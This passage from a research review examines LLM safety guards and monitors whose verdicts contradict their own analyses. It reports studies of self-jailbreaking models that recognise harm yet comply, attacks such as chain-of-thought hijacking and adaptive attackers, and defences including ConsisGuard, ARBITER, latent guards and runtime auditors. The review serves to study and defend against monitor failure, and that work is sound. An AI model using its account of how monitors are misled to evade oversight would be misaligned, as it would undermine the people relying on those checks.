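The search terms included ordinary words such as "production" and "consequence", which could easily occur by chance in thousands of analyses of harmful requests. A count of zero may therefore mean that the search did not work as intended. The search could also miss an unusual paraphrase.

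The researchers searched the judge's reasoning for mentions of the consequences, but did not check what it concluded about each reply. Even a reliable count of zero mentions would therefore not show that the reasoning remained correct. When the judge became more lenient, its reasoning could have classified a borderline reply as merely informative, and the "safe" verdict would then have followed from that reasoning.

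Marioriyad and colleagues' experiment with invented dates leaves the same question open, because a reason that omits the dates can still support the choice.

*Context Over Content* also does not test an outside attacker, since only the operator normally writes the system prompt. Its findings apply more directly to operators, who could bias a monitor by describing the consequences of its verdicts.

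### A changed verdict beside a correct analysis

Some defence papers treat a mismatch between reasoning and verdict as a threat. *TraceGuard* (2026) proposes a separate verifier that checks whether each step of a model's reasoning is valid, supported by evidence and consistent with the final verdict. The threats it considers include models that reach an answer first and then generate reasoning to justify it. A proposed defence does not show how often an attacker can cause this mismatch in a monitor.

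To learn whether manipulation misleads a monitor's analysis or makes its verdict contradict that analysis, researchers would need to read both from a monitor that writes its analysis first. Suppose the monitor normally misses ten of 100 harmful requests, and its analysis identifies the violation in one of those ten. Under manipulation, it misses 30. If the analysis identifies the violation in two of the 30, nearly all the additional misses come from a misled analysis. If it identifies the violation in 18, most of the additional misses come from verdicts that contradict the analysis.

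The researchers would also have to run the unmanipulated requests more than once, since a monitor might contradict itself on 2% of them in one run and 3% in the next.

One monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them, according to AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), which summarises the institute's paper *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026). A test may therefore find no contradictions because its attacks were unlikely to cause any.

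### Models that police themselves

Reasoning models often identify a request as harmful and then answer it. This resembles under-enforcement by a monitor, except that the model is deciding whether to help the user and a monitor only classifies the request.

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) gave 313 undisguised harmful requests to models that had received further training in mathematics, code or similar subjects. The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of such requests before the training and to between 60% and 95% afterwards.

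In 20% to 60% of these harmful answers, depending on the model, the reasoning included an objection to the request, followed by a justification for answering anyway. For example, the justification might be that the user was a security professional or was writing fiction, although the user had mentioned neither. The researchers used GPT-5 to identify these passages and checked its results against 250 cases they had labelled by hand. Of the cases it flagged, 93.9% were correct, and it found 93.0% of the real ones.

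In their reasoning, the models recognised the request as harmful or illegal in more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases. Three of the models also labelled the same requests "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time when asked only to classify them. This is good evidence that a model can recognise harm and still act as though it had not. It is also mildly encouraging for monitors, because the failure largely disappeared when the models only had to choose a label, although nobody was trying to manipulate them during that test.

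The full reasoning weakens the case for calling this a contradiction. Yong and Bach found that one model's internal signal for harmfulness fell after the model invented an innocent explanation, and that strengthening the signal at that point made the model refuse again. The later reasoning had apparently changed the model's assessment of the request, and its decision to answer followed from the new assessment.

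*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern on 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a benchmark that tests resistance to jailbreaks. The study divided each model's reasoning into identifying a risk, analysing it and choosing a response. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases analysed, and 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1, the model had identified the risk but later overrode its own judgement.

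They also classified how five models overrode their judgement:

| Pattern | Share of overrides |
|---|---|
| The model answered but added a warning | 57% to 59% |
| The model reinterpreted the request as innocent | 37% to 41% |
| The model became caught in faulty logic | 2% to 5% |

A monitor that can output only "safe" or "unsafe" cannot directly do the equivalent of answering with a warning, so the most common pattern may not carry over. It could reinterpret a harmful request as innocent, but then the analysis would again be misled and the verdict would follow from it. Both teams reduced the problem with further training, which changed how the models reasoned about requests rather than how they turned a finished analysis into a label.

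## Defences against inconsistent verdicts

A developer can train a guard so that its verdicts follow from its analyses, change what the guard writes before its verdict, or have a second program check the finished output for contradictions. Researchers have tried all three, and several teams tested jailbreaks, but none tested an attack designed to make a guard's verdict contradict a correct analysis.

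### Training the verdict to follow the analysis

Wang and colleagues built ConsisGuard to reduce both under-enforcement and over-enforcement. They trained it in four steps:

1. A larger model, DeepSeek-R1, received a safety policy, a text and the correct label, and wrote an analysis leading to that label. The policy covered 25 categories of risk, and the texts came from GuardReasoner's training data.
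2. An automatic evaluator scored each example for policy grounding and decision entailment. The team discarded examples whose combined score fell below a threshold.
3. The guard, a Qwen2.5 model with three or seven billion parameters, learned to reproduce the remaining analyses and labels.
4. The team identified the internal components tied to the analysis and to the verdict, and trained the guard to keep their activity close to a reference pattern.

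The components in the last step are attention heads, which control how strongly each earlier piece of text influences the next. The team used causal tracing to find the heads that matter for writing the analysis and those that matter for choosing the label. They added up the average activity of the first group to get a vector v_R, and did the same for the second group to get v_Y. Examples with high consistency scores supplied the reference vectors, v_R\* and v_Y\*, which stayed fixed. The alignment loss is

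L_fc = ‖v_R − v_R\*‖² + ‖v_Y − v_Y\*‖² + η‖(v_Y − v_R) − (v_Y\* − v_R\*)‖²

The first two terms penalise each vector for moving away from its reference. The third, with weight η, penalises a change in the difference between the two vectors. It is zero if both drift by the same amount in the same direction, but if they drift by that amount in opposite directions and η is 1, it is four times as large as either of the other terms. The loss therefore most heavily penalises changes that move the two vectors apart.

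The full training loss is

L = L_sft + α × L_fc + γ × L_ref

L_sft = −log P(R, Y\* | C, X), which is small when the guard gives a high probability to the filtered analysis R and the correct label Y\*, given the policy C and the text X. L_ref penalises the guard for departing from its output probabilities at the end of the third step. The weights α and γ balance the three parts, and Wang and colleagues found that moderate values worked best.

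The alignment loss trains the guard to resemble internally a guard whose labels followed from its analyses, but it does not measure whether the label follows from the analysis in a particular case.

### How much each step contributed

The team removed parts of the training in turn. These are the results for the seven-billion-parameter guard:

| Version | F1 on prompts | F1 on replies | Consistency on prompts (of 10) |
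|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 69.94 | 68.05 | 8.02 |
| Without the distilled analyses | 75.90 | 77.85 | 9.13 |
| Without the internal alignment | 81.10 | 80.78 | 9.11 |
| Full training | 81.58 | 81.65 | 9.39 |

Most of the gain in F1 came from training on the analyses. Internal alignment, ConsisGuard's new idea, added 0.48 points on prompts and 0.87 on replies. The choice of components seemed to matter. Aligning randomly chosen heads helped little, and aligning the model's last layer helped more, but less than aligning the heads that causal tracing identified.

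Removing the policy-grounding filter lowered F1 on prompts by 1.68 points, while removing the decision-entailment filter lowered it by 0.70. Only the decision-entailment filter targets labels that contradict their analyses. It may have had few contradictions to remove, because DeepSeek-R1 already had the correct label when it wrote each analysis.

The larger version of ConsisGuard leads GuardReasoner by only 0.76 points on prompts and 0.43 on replies, and the smaller version by 0.49 and 0.31. These leads may come more from the base model than from the method. GuardReasoner uses Llama models, and when Wang and colleagues applied ConsisGuard's training to Llama models of three and eight billion parameters, the results were slightly below GuardReasoner's in all four comparisons. On prompts, for example, the eight-billion-parameter version scored 80.59 and GuardReasoner scored 80.82.

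ConsisGuard's reduction in self-contradiction is a better argument for it than its F1 score, which does not measure consistency. The team's charts show fewer cases of both under-enforcement and over-enforcement after the full training. However, the evaluator that produced these results uses the same criteria as the one that filtered the training data, so the guard may partly have learned to write text that this evaluator rates highly. The benchmarks contain jailbreaks, but these target chat models. A guard that rarely contradicts itself on such text could still do so often on text written to cause a contradiction.

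### Arguing both sides

Most reasoning guards learn from explanations of a label chosen beforehand. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) argue in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* that this teaches a guard to defend one reading of a prompt. Their guard, ARBITER, writes the best case for calling the prompt safe, then the best case for calling it unsafe, and then a comparison of the two. Finally, it names the winning side and prints a label, along with any words that make the prompt unsafe.

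Suppose a user asks how to kill a process that keeps restarting. The safe case might be that the user wants to stop a faulty program, and the unsafe case that they want to disable security software. The deliberation could then select the safe case on the grounds that the prompt doesn't mention security software. Each case is limited to 24 tokens and the deliberation to 40.

ARBITER's base model, a Llama model with eight billion parameters, generated its own training examples from the prompts without access to the correct labels. Islam and colleagues then added the correct label to each example. Ordinary training averages the loss over every token, so dozens of reasoning tokens outweigh the one-word label. ARBITER instead averages the loss separately over each part of the output and gives the label ten times the weight of the reasoning. Another term in the loss encourages the model's internal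 representation of the deliberation to resemble that of the correct hypothesis.

Two human annotators read ARBITER's output for 200 prompts, half of them safe. The deliberation agreed with the final label in only about 85% of cases, even though the winner the guard named just before the label matched it 99.5% of the time. The disagreement rate of roughly 15% is far above most of the contradiction rates that automatic auditors have reported for other models.

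Some of these cases may not be true contradictions. A deliberation that ran out of tokens before choosing a side could not agree with any label, and about 15% of outputs also failed a test that checked, among other things, whether the deliberation chose a side. The training method may also explain some of the contradictions. The base model must sometimes have reached the wrong answer in its deliberation, and the team describes no step that removed such examples. The guard would then have been trained on mistaken deliberations followed by correct labels, which teaches it to ignore its own conclusion.

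ARBITER's labels were apparently more accurate than its deliberations. The deliberation reached the correct answer in about 80% of the 200 cases. The guard's labels would be right about 86% of the time on an evenly split sample, judging by its error rates on the full test set of about 13.5% for safe prompts and 14% for unsafe ones. Always trusting the deliberation over the label would probably have lowered this guard's accuracy.

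ARBITER achieved F1 scores of 87.23, 89.10 and 82.30 on three benchmarks when its training data came from the same source as the test data. Arguing both sides may not explain these scores, because a guard trained with the same loss that wrote a single ordinary line of reasoning did slightly better on two of the three benchmarks. But the two-sided version did better in all six comparisons where the test data came from a different source, so its advantage seems to be on unfamiliar material.

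ARBITER also detected 96.15% of the jailbreaks in WildJailbreak while flagging 7.62% of the harmless prompts. It flagged 4.80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words. The jailbreaks came from an existing collection and were not written to target ARBITER. An attacker who knew the design could try to mislead the deliberation itself by giving the guard a persuasive case for safety to repeat.

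### Reasoning without writing it down

A latent-reasoning guard reasons in its internal states and outputs only a label. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) introduced *CoLaGuard*, which learns from written analyses early in training and then compresses them into a few internal steps. Its output contains no written analysis for the label to contradict, but this also means reviewers have no analysis to read.

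In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) try to keep the guard fast while still making explanations available. They started from GuardReasoner, which writes a piece of reasoning for each of its three labels (harmful request, refusal and harmful reply). In three stages of training, they replaced these pieces one at a time with internal states that the model feeds back to itself as input. The trained guard stops when it estimates that it has reasoned enough, which takes two or three of these internal steps on average. A separate model with one billion parameters can then use the conversation and the guard's internal states to write an explanation on request. Training this model does not affect the guard.

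The team measured several designs on the same tests, with F1 averaged over the three labels:

| Guard | What it writes | Mean F1 | Time to decide | Extra time to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Label only | 84.50 | 64 ms | No explanation |
| WildGuard | Label only | 81.68 | 74 ms | No explanation |
| GuardReasoner-8B | Analysis, then label | 83.95 | 792 ms | None needed |
| ThinkGuard-8B | Label, then explanation | 78.55 | 38 ms | 1,453 ms |
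| REALGUARD-8B | Label, with explanation on request | 84.91 | 57 ms | 245 ms |

Qwen3Guard's score depends on how the researchers map its output to two labels, and a stricter mapping gives 82.82. GuardReasoner's developers reported a much shorter time per query than this table does, presumably because they used a different set-up, so the times here are useful only for comparing these guards with each other.

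On 3,095 adversarial examples from three public collections, the three-billion-parameter REALGUARD scored 94.05 and GuardReasoner at the same size scored 93.97. Dropping the written analysis therefore did not make the guard weaker against these known attacks. CoLaGuard, though larger, scored 88.15.

The explanations need more caution, because most of what makes one acceptable can come from reading the conversation afresh, with little information about how the guard decided. A language model judged 87.73% of the eight-billion-parameter guard's explanations acceptable, and people who checked 386 explanations agreed with the model 94.8% of the time. But a version given only the conversation, without the guard's internal states, still reached 83.75%. Liu, Li and colleagues give an example of a fluent explanation for a wrong decision and accept that useful explanations need not be causally faithful.

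### A latent version of ARBITER

The ARBITER team also built a latent guard, LR-Guard, described in Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*. LR-Guard replaces the written arguments with 32 special tokens placed after the prompt: eight for the safe case, eight for the unsafe case and 16 for the deliberation. It processes them all in a single pass, then prints its answer. It was trained to match ARBITER's internal states at each stage, ARBITER's label probabilities and the correct labels. A second set of trained weights can turn LR-Guard's internal states into text on request.

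LR-Guard's F1 was higher than ARBITER's in six of nine combinations of training and test data. It was also 19.4 times as fast on a single prompt, taking 0.51 seconds on an H100 graphics processor compared with ARBITER's 9.82. The ARBITER paper's figure of 0.664 seconds matches the time per prompt in batches of 50, so it understates how long one user might wait. With text reconstruction on, LR-Guard took 2.8 seconds. It detected 96.70% of the WildJailbreak attacks, slightly more than ARBITER, but flagged more of the harmless prompts (9.05%).

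There is some causal evidence that the latent reasoning affects the verdict. Islam and colleagues replaced the internal states at the 32 special tokens with states from another prompt that the guard had classified correctly. On average, the guard became more confident in the right answer when the two prompts had the same correct label, and it generally became less confident when they had opposite labels. Few written analyses have been shown to affect the verdict in a comparable test.

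The reconstructed text is a less reliable guide. One annotator read it for 100 prompts and found that all three parts preserved the meaning of ARBITER's original text in 72% of cases. The reconstructed deliberation agreed with LR-Guard's label in 85%, about the same as for ARBITER itself. LR-Guard reproduced ARBITER's reasoning, and apparently its contradictions too, but a reviewer would see them only by requesting the text, and even then could not tell whether a mismatch came from the decision or from a poor reconstruction.

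### What label-only guards give up

The simplest way to remove visible disagreement is to have the monitor output only a label. Qwen3Guard's results show that such a guard can be fast and accurate, and the small classifier LeanGuard did well on the same kind of benchmark. The parser is also less likely to misread a short output.

If a guard outputs only a label, a developer who finds a wrong label cannot tell whether the guard misread the request, misinterpreted the policy, or detected the harm and passed the request anyway. Tests on Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard suggest that the last of these can happen in label-only guards. A runtime check for contradictions is also impossible, because there is no analysis to compare with the label.

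Giving labels directly may also reduce accuracy, but the evidence conflicts. Liu, Li and colleagues trained the same GuardReasoner checkpoints to do this, and the eight-billion-parameter version scored 82.95, compared with 85.02 for latent reasoning. Na's label-only guard lost no accuracy, but unlike these checkpoints, it had never been trained to reason.

A label-only or latent guard is probably the better choice for a service that checks millions of ordinary chat messages. A written analysis is more valuable where each decision matters and somebody will read the analysis, for example when an agent requests a money transfer.

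### A second model that checks the verdict

A runtime audit adds a second model, the auditor, without changing the guard. The auditor reads the guard's analysis and label and reports whether the label follows from the analysis. If it does not, the system can block the request or send it to a person. The audit usually needs to cover only "safe" verdicts, since the guard has already stopped the rest. Its result must apply to the exact request or action that the system then carries out, just as an approval must. The developer must also decide whether the system allows or blocks the request when the auditor's output is unreadable.

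Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, tested how well language models do this job. She took transcripts of an AI model answering questions about situations such as an unexpected shutdown, and edited many of them so that the answer no longer fitted the reasoning. The benchmark has 60 transcripts. Three models received the same instructions for finding the mismatches:

| Auditor | Precision | Recall |
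|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.92 | 0.39 |

The best auditor missed more than a quarter of the cases. Its recall was slightly better, at 0.75, on transcripts whose answer differed from the conclusion reached in the reasoning, the type closest to under-enforcement. It identified none of the five transcripts in which the reasoning contradicted itself. DeepSeek V4 Flash often failed to produce a readable result.

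Opus correctly passed all 15 consistent transcripts, but an auditor that wrongly flags 10% of consistent outputs would do the same about one time in five. Confirming a false-positive rate near 1% would take several hundred consistent examples.

Santano then ran the auditor on ordinary safety evaluations, where it flagged 0% to 26% of cases, depending on the model and the task. Most flagged cases had thin or missing reasoning, and for some models the auditor had only a summary of the reasoning, or none. A guard that writes one-sentence analyses to save time could trigger many such flags without contradicting itself. In another flagged case, a model's reasoning included the option of giving some general advice but settled on "a brief refusal", and the model refused. A different reader might well have called that consistent.

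### Auditing a self-driving car

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) studied a related audit for self-driving cars in *Drive the Thoughts*. They used Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA model that writes a short statement such as "change lane left" and then produces a path for the next 6.4 seconds. Reviewers first checked 150 statements against the scene and found a third unreliable, usually because the statement described something that was not there. In 26 of the remaining 100 cases, the path did not match the statement.

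An auditor based on Claude Opus 5.5 caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged four of the 74 matching pairs. When given only the path's raw coordinates, it caught 18 and wrongly flagged 15, mostly because a car following a bend looks as though it is changing lanes. When also given the path's position relative to the lane, even a model with four billion parameters did better than Opus had with raw coordinates alone. An auditor of guards might similarly need the full policy, including its exceptions, to tell whether an analysis supports a label.

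People judged seven of the 26 mismatched paths unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched the car's statements. A perfect consistency audit would therefore have caught seven of the nine unsafe paths and missed the two in which the car planned to do what it had said. Of 15 further unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, five matched their statements.

### A worked case

Suppose a guard receives 100,000 requests, 1,000 of which are harmful. It analyses 900 of the harmful requests correctly but labels 5% of those "safe". It misreads the other 100 and labels them "safe" as well. For simplicity, assume it never flags a harmless request. An auditor then checks every "safe" verdict. It detects 90% of contradictions and wrongly flags 1% of consistent outputs.

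| Requests | Number | Auditor flags |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, analysed correctly and labelled "harmful" | 855 | Not audited |
| Harmful, analysed correctly but labelled "safe" | 45 | About 40 |
| Harmful, misread and labelled "safe" | 100 | About 1 |
| Harmless, labelled "safe" | 99,000 | 990 |

If reviewers then decide every flagged case correctly, the system stops nearly 90% of harmful requests, up from 85.5%. The reviewers have to read about 1,030 requests to find about 41 harmful ones, or one in 25, which takes 34 hours at two minutes per request. Blocking everything the auditor flags would save this work but reject about 990 harmless requests.

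The assumed auditor is better than those that researchers have measured. An auditor with the 71% recall of Santano's best would recover 32 of the 45. One with the rates from the driving study would recover about 36 but also flag around 5,350 harmless requests. Neither study tested a guard, so these figures are only rough indications.

The assumed 5% matters just as much. In the worked case, 45 of the guard's 145 misses, or 31%, contain a contradiction. In *GuardianBench* (2026), a benchmark of hazards that depend on the scene in which a robot or similar system acts, only 6.9% of 19,136 wrong verdicts contradicted the model's own assessment of the risk. The comparison is loose because those errors include excessive warnings as well as missed hazards. But if 6.9% of the guard's misses were contradictions, there would be about seven, alongside the 100 misread requests. The auditor would recover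 six or seven and still send 990 harmless requests to review.

An operator can reduce the auditing load by auditing only some decisions, such as an agent's irreversible actions. It can also require stronger grounds before the auditor changes a verdict. *AEGIS* (2026), a system that looks for security flaws in code, lets its auditor overturn a verdict only by naming a specific error in the reasoning that undermines the conclusion. This should reduce false alarms, though it may also reduce recall somewhat.

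In AEGIS, the auditor can also clear code that the first model called vulnerable. A monitor's auditor should probably only be able to make a verdict stricter, like GLiGuard's rule for combining labels. Otherwise, an attacker who failed to fool the guard would get a second chance with the auditor.

### When the guard and the auditor share a weakness

The 90% recall in the worked case is an average over ordinary contradictions. What matters under attack is how often the auditor fails on the particular requests that made the guard fail:

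P(both fail) = P(guard fails) × P(auditor fails, given that the guard failed)

If the guard and the auditor failed independently, the auditor would miss its usual 10% of the 45 attacks that the guard labelled "safe" and recover about 40. If the text that pushed the guard's label to "safe" also works on the auditor half of the time, the auditor recovers only about 22. Shared failures are more likely when the same model does both jobs, since the two have the same training and probably respond to the same misleading cues.

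A different model may help, as Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2 did not have the same weakness. But models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so a developer would have to run both on the same attacks and count how often they fail together. None of the audit studies did this.

An auditor that reads the request can detect when the analysis misreads it, but it also receives the attacker's text directly. If the auditor reads only the analysis and the label, it is harder to manipulate because the attacker's words reach it only where the guard quotes or paraphrases them, but it will pass every misreading that leads to a matching label. A system could use both kinds of auditor, but this would require another model call and produce more false alarms.

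Flagging a contradiction also doesn't show whether the analysis or the verdict is wrong, and for ARBITER it was apparently more often the analysis. Human review is safer than automatic correction when people have time for it.

### Auditing as one layer of several

Liu, Wu and Sakuma (2026), in *Capability-Routed Guard*, combined an audit with other defences and tested the result against attacks on reasoning models. Their system protects the model that answers the user. It works in five stages:

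1. An auxiliary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, separates what the user is asking for from the surrounding material, such as claimed permissions or ready-made reasoning, and scores the risk.
2. The software blocks high-risk requests, allows low-risk ones, and limits how much the main model may reason about those in between.
3. If the auxiliary model has substantially rewritten a request, the main model receives only the rewritten version.
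4. TraceCheck, the audit, compares the main model's visible reasoning and its answer with the task that the first stage extracted.
5. A fallback answers requests that the first stage found harmless but the main model refused.

The team tested five families of attack on two main models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, both now well behind the current models. Without a defence, the families' success rates on Gemini ranged from 57% to 100% on the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set. With the full system, no family's success rate exceeded 15% on either model. Chain-of-thought hijacking, which remained the most effective family on Gemini, fell from 100% to 12%. Llama Guard 3 reduced it only to 98%.

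Harmless users were affected slightly on Gemini, where the share of XSTest prompts that went unanswered rose from 11.4% to 12.0%. On o4-mini, the share rose from 4.8% to 8.8%.

The team removed the layers one at a time to measure how much each contributed. Without TraceCheck, chain-of-thought hijacking succeeded 26% of the time on Gemini instead of 12%. The other layers therefore stopped 74 of every 100 attacks, and TraceCheck stopped 14 of the remaining 26. TraceCheck was a useful last layer, but most of the protection came from sorting and rewriting requests before the main model received them. Replacing the structured first stage with a simple prompt filter mainly hurt harmless users, raising the share of unanswered XSTest prompts to 28.4%.

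TraceCheck also differs from a pure consistency audit in that it compares the answer with a task that another model extracted before the main model began to reason. If an attack corrupts the reasoning and the answer follows from it, TraceCheck can still detect that both have departed from the task, whereas a consistency audit would find no contradiction. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a check for contradictions alone would perform.

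The same auxiliary model performs the extraction and the audit, with different prompts, so a weakness in it could affect both. With o4-mini in place of Gemini 2.5 Flash, chain-of-thought hijacking succeeded 14% of the time, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro it succeeded 9% of the time, so the defence does not depend on one particular model. These tests did not use different models for the two steps.

Liu, Wu and Sakuma tested an adaptive attacker in one experiment on Gemini. The attacker knew the auxiliary model's instructions and changed the hijacking prompts to get past the early layers. Those layers blocked fewer requests, but TraceCheck caught the extra ones, and the overall success rate did not change. The changes they describe targeted the extraction, the rewriting and the fallback. They mention no attempt to write prompts that would also deceive TraceCheck, and they do not claim that the system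 would withstand every adaptive attack.
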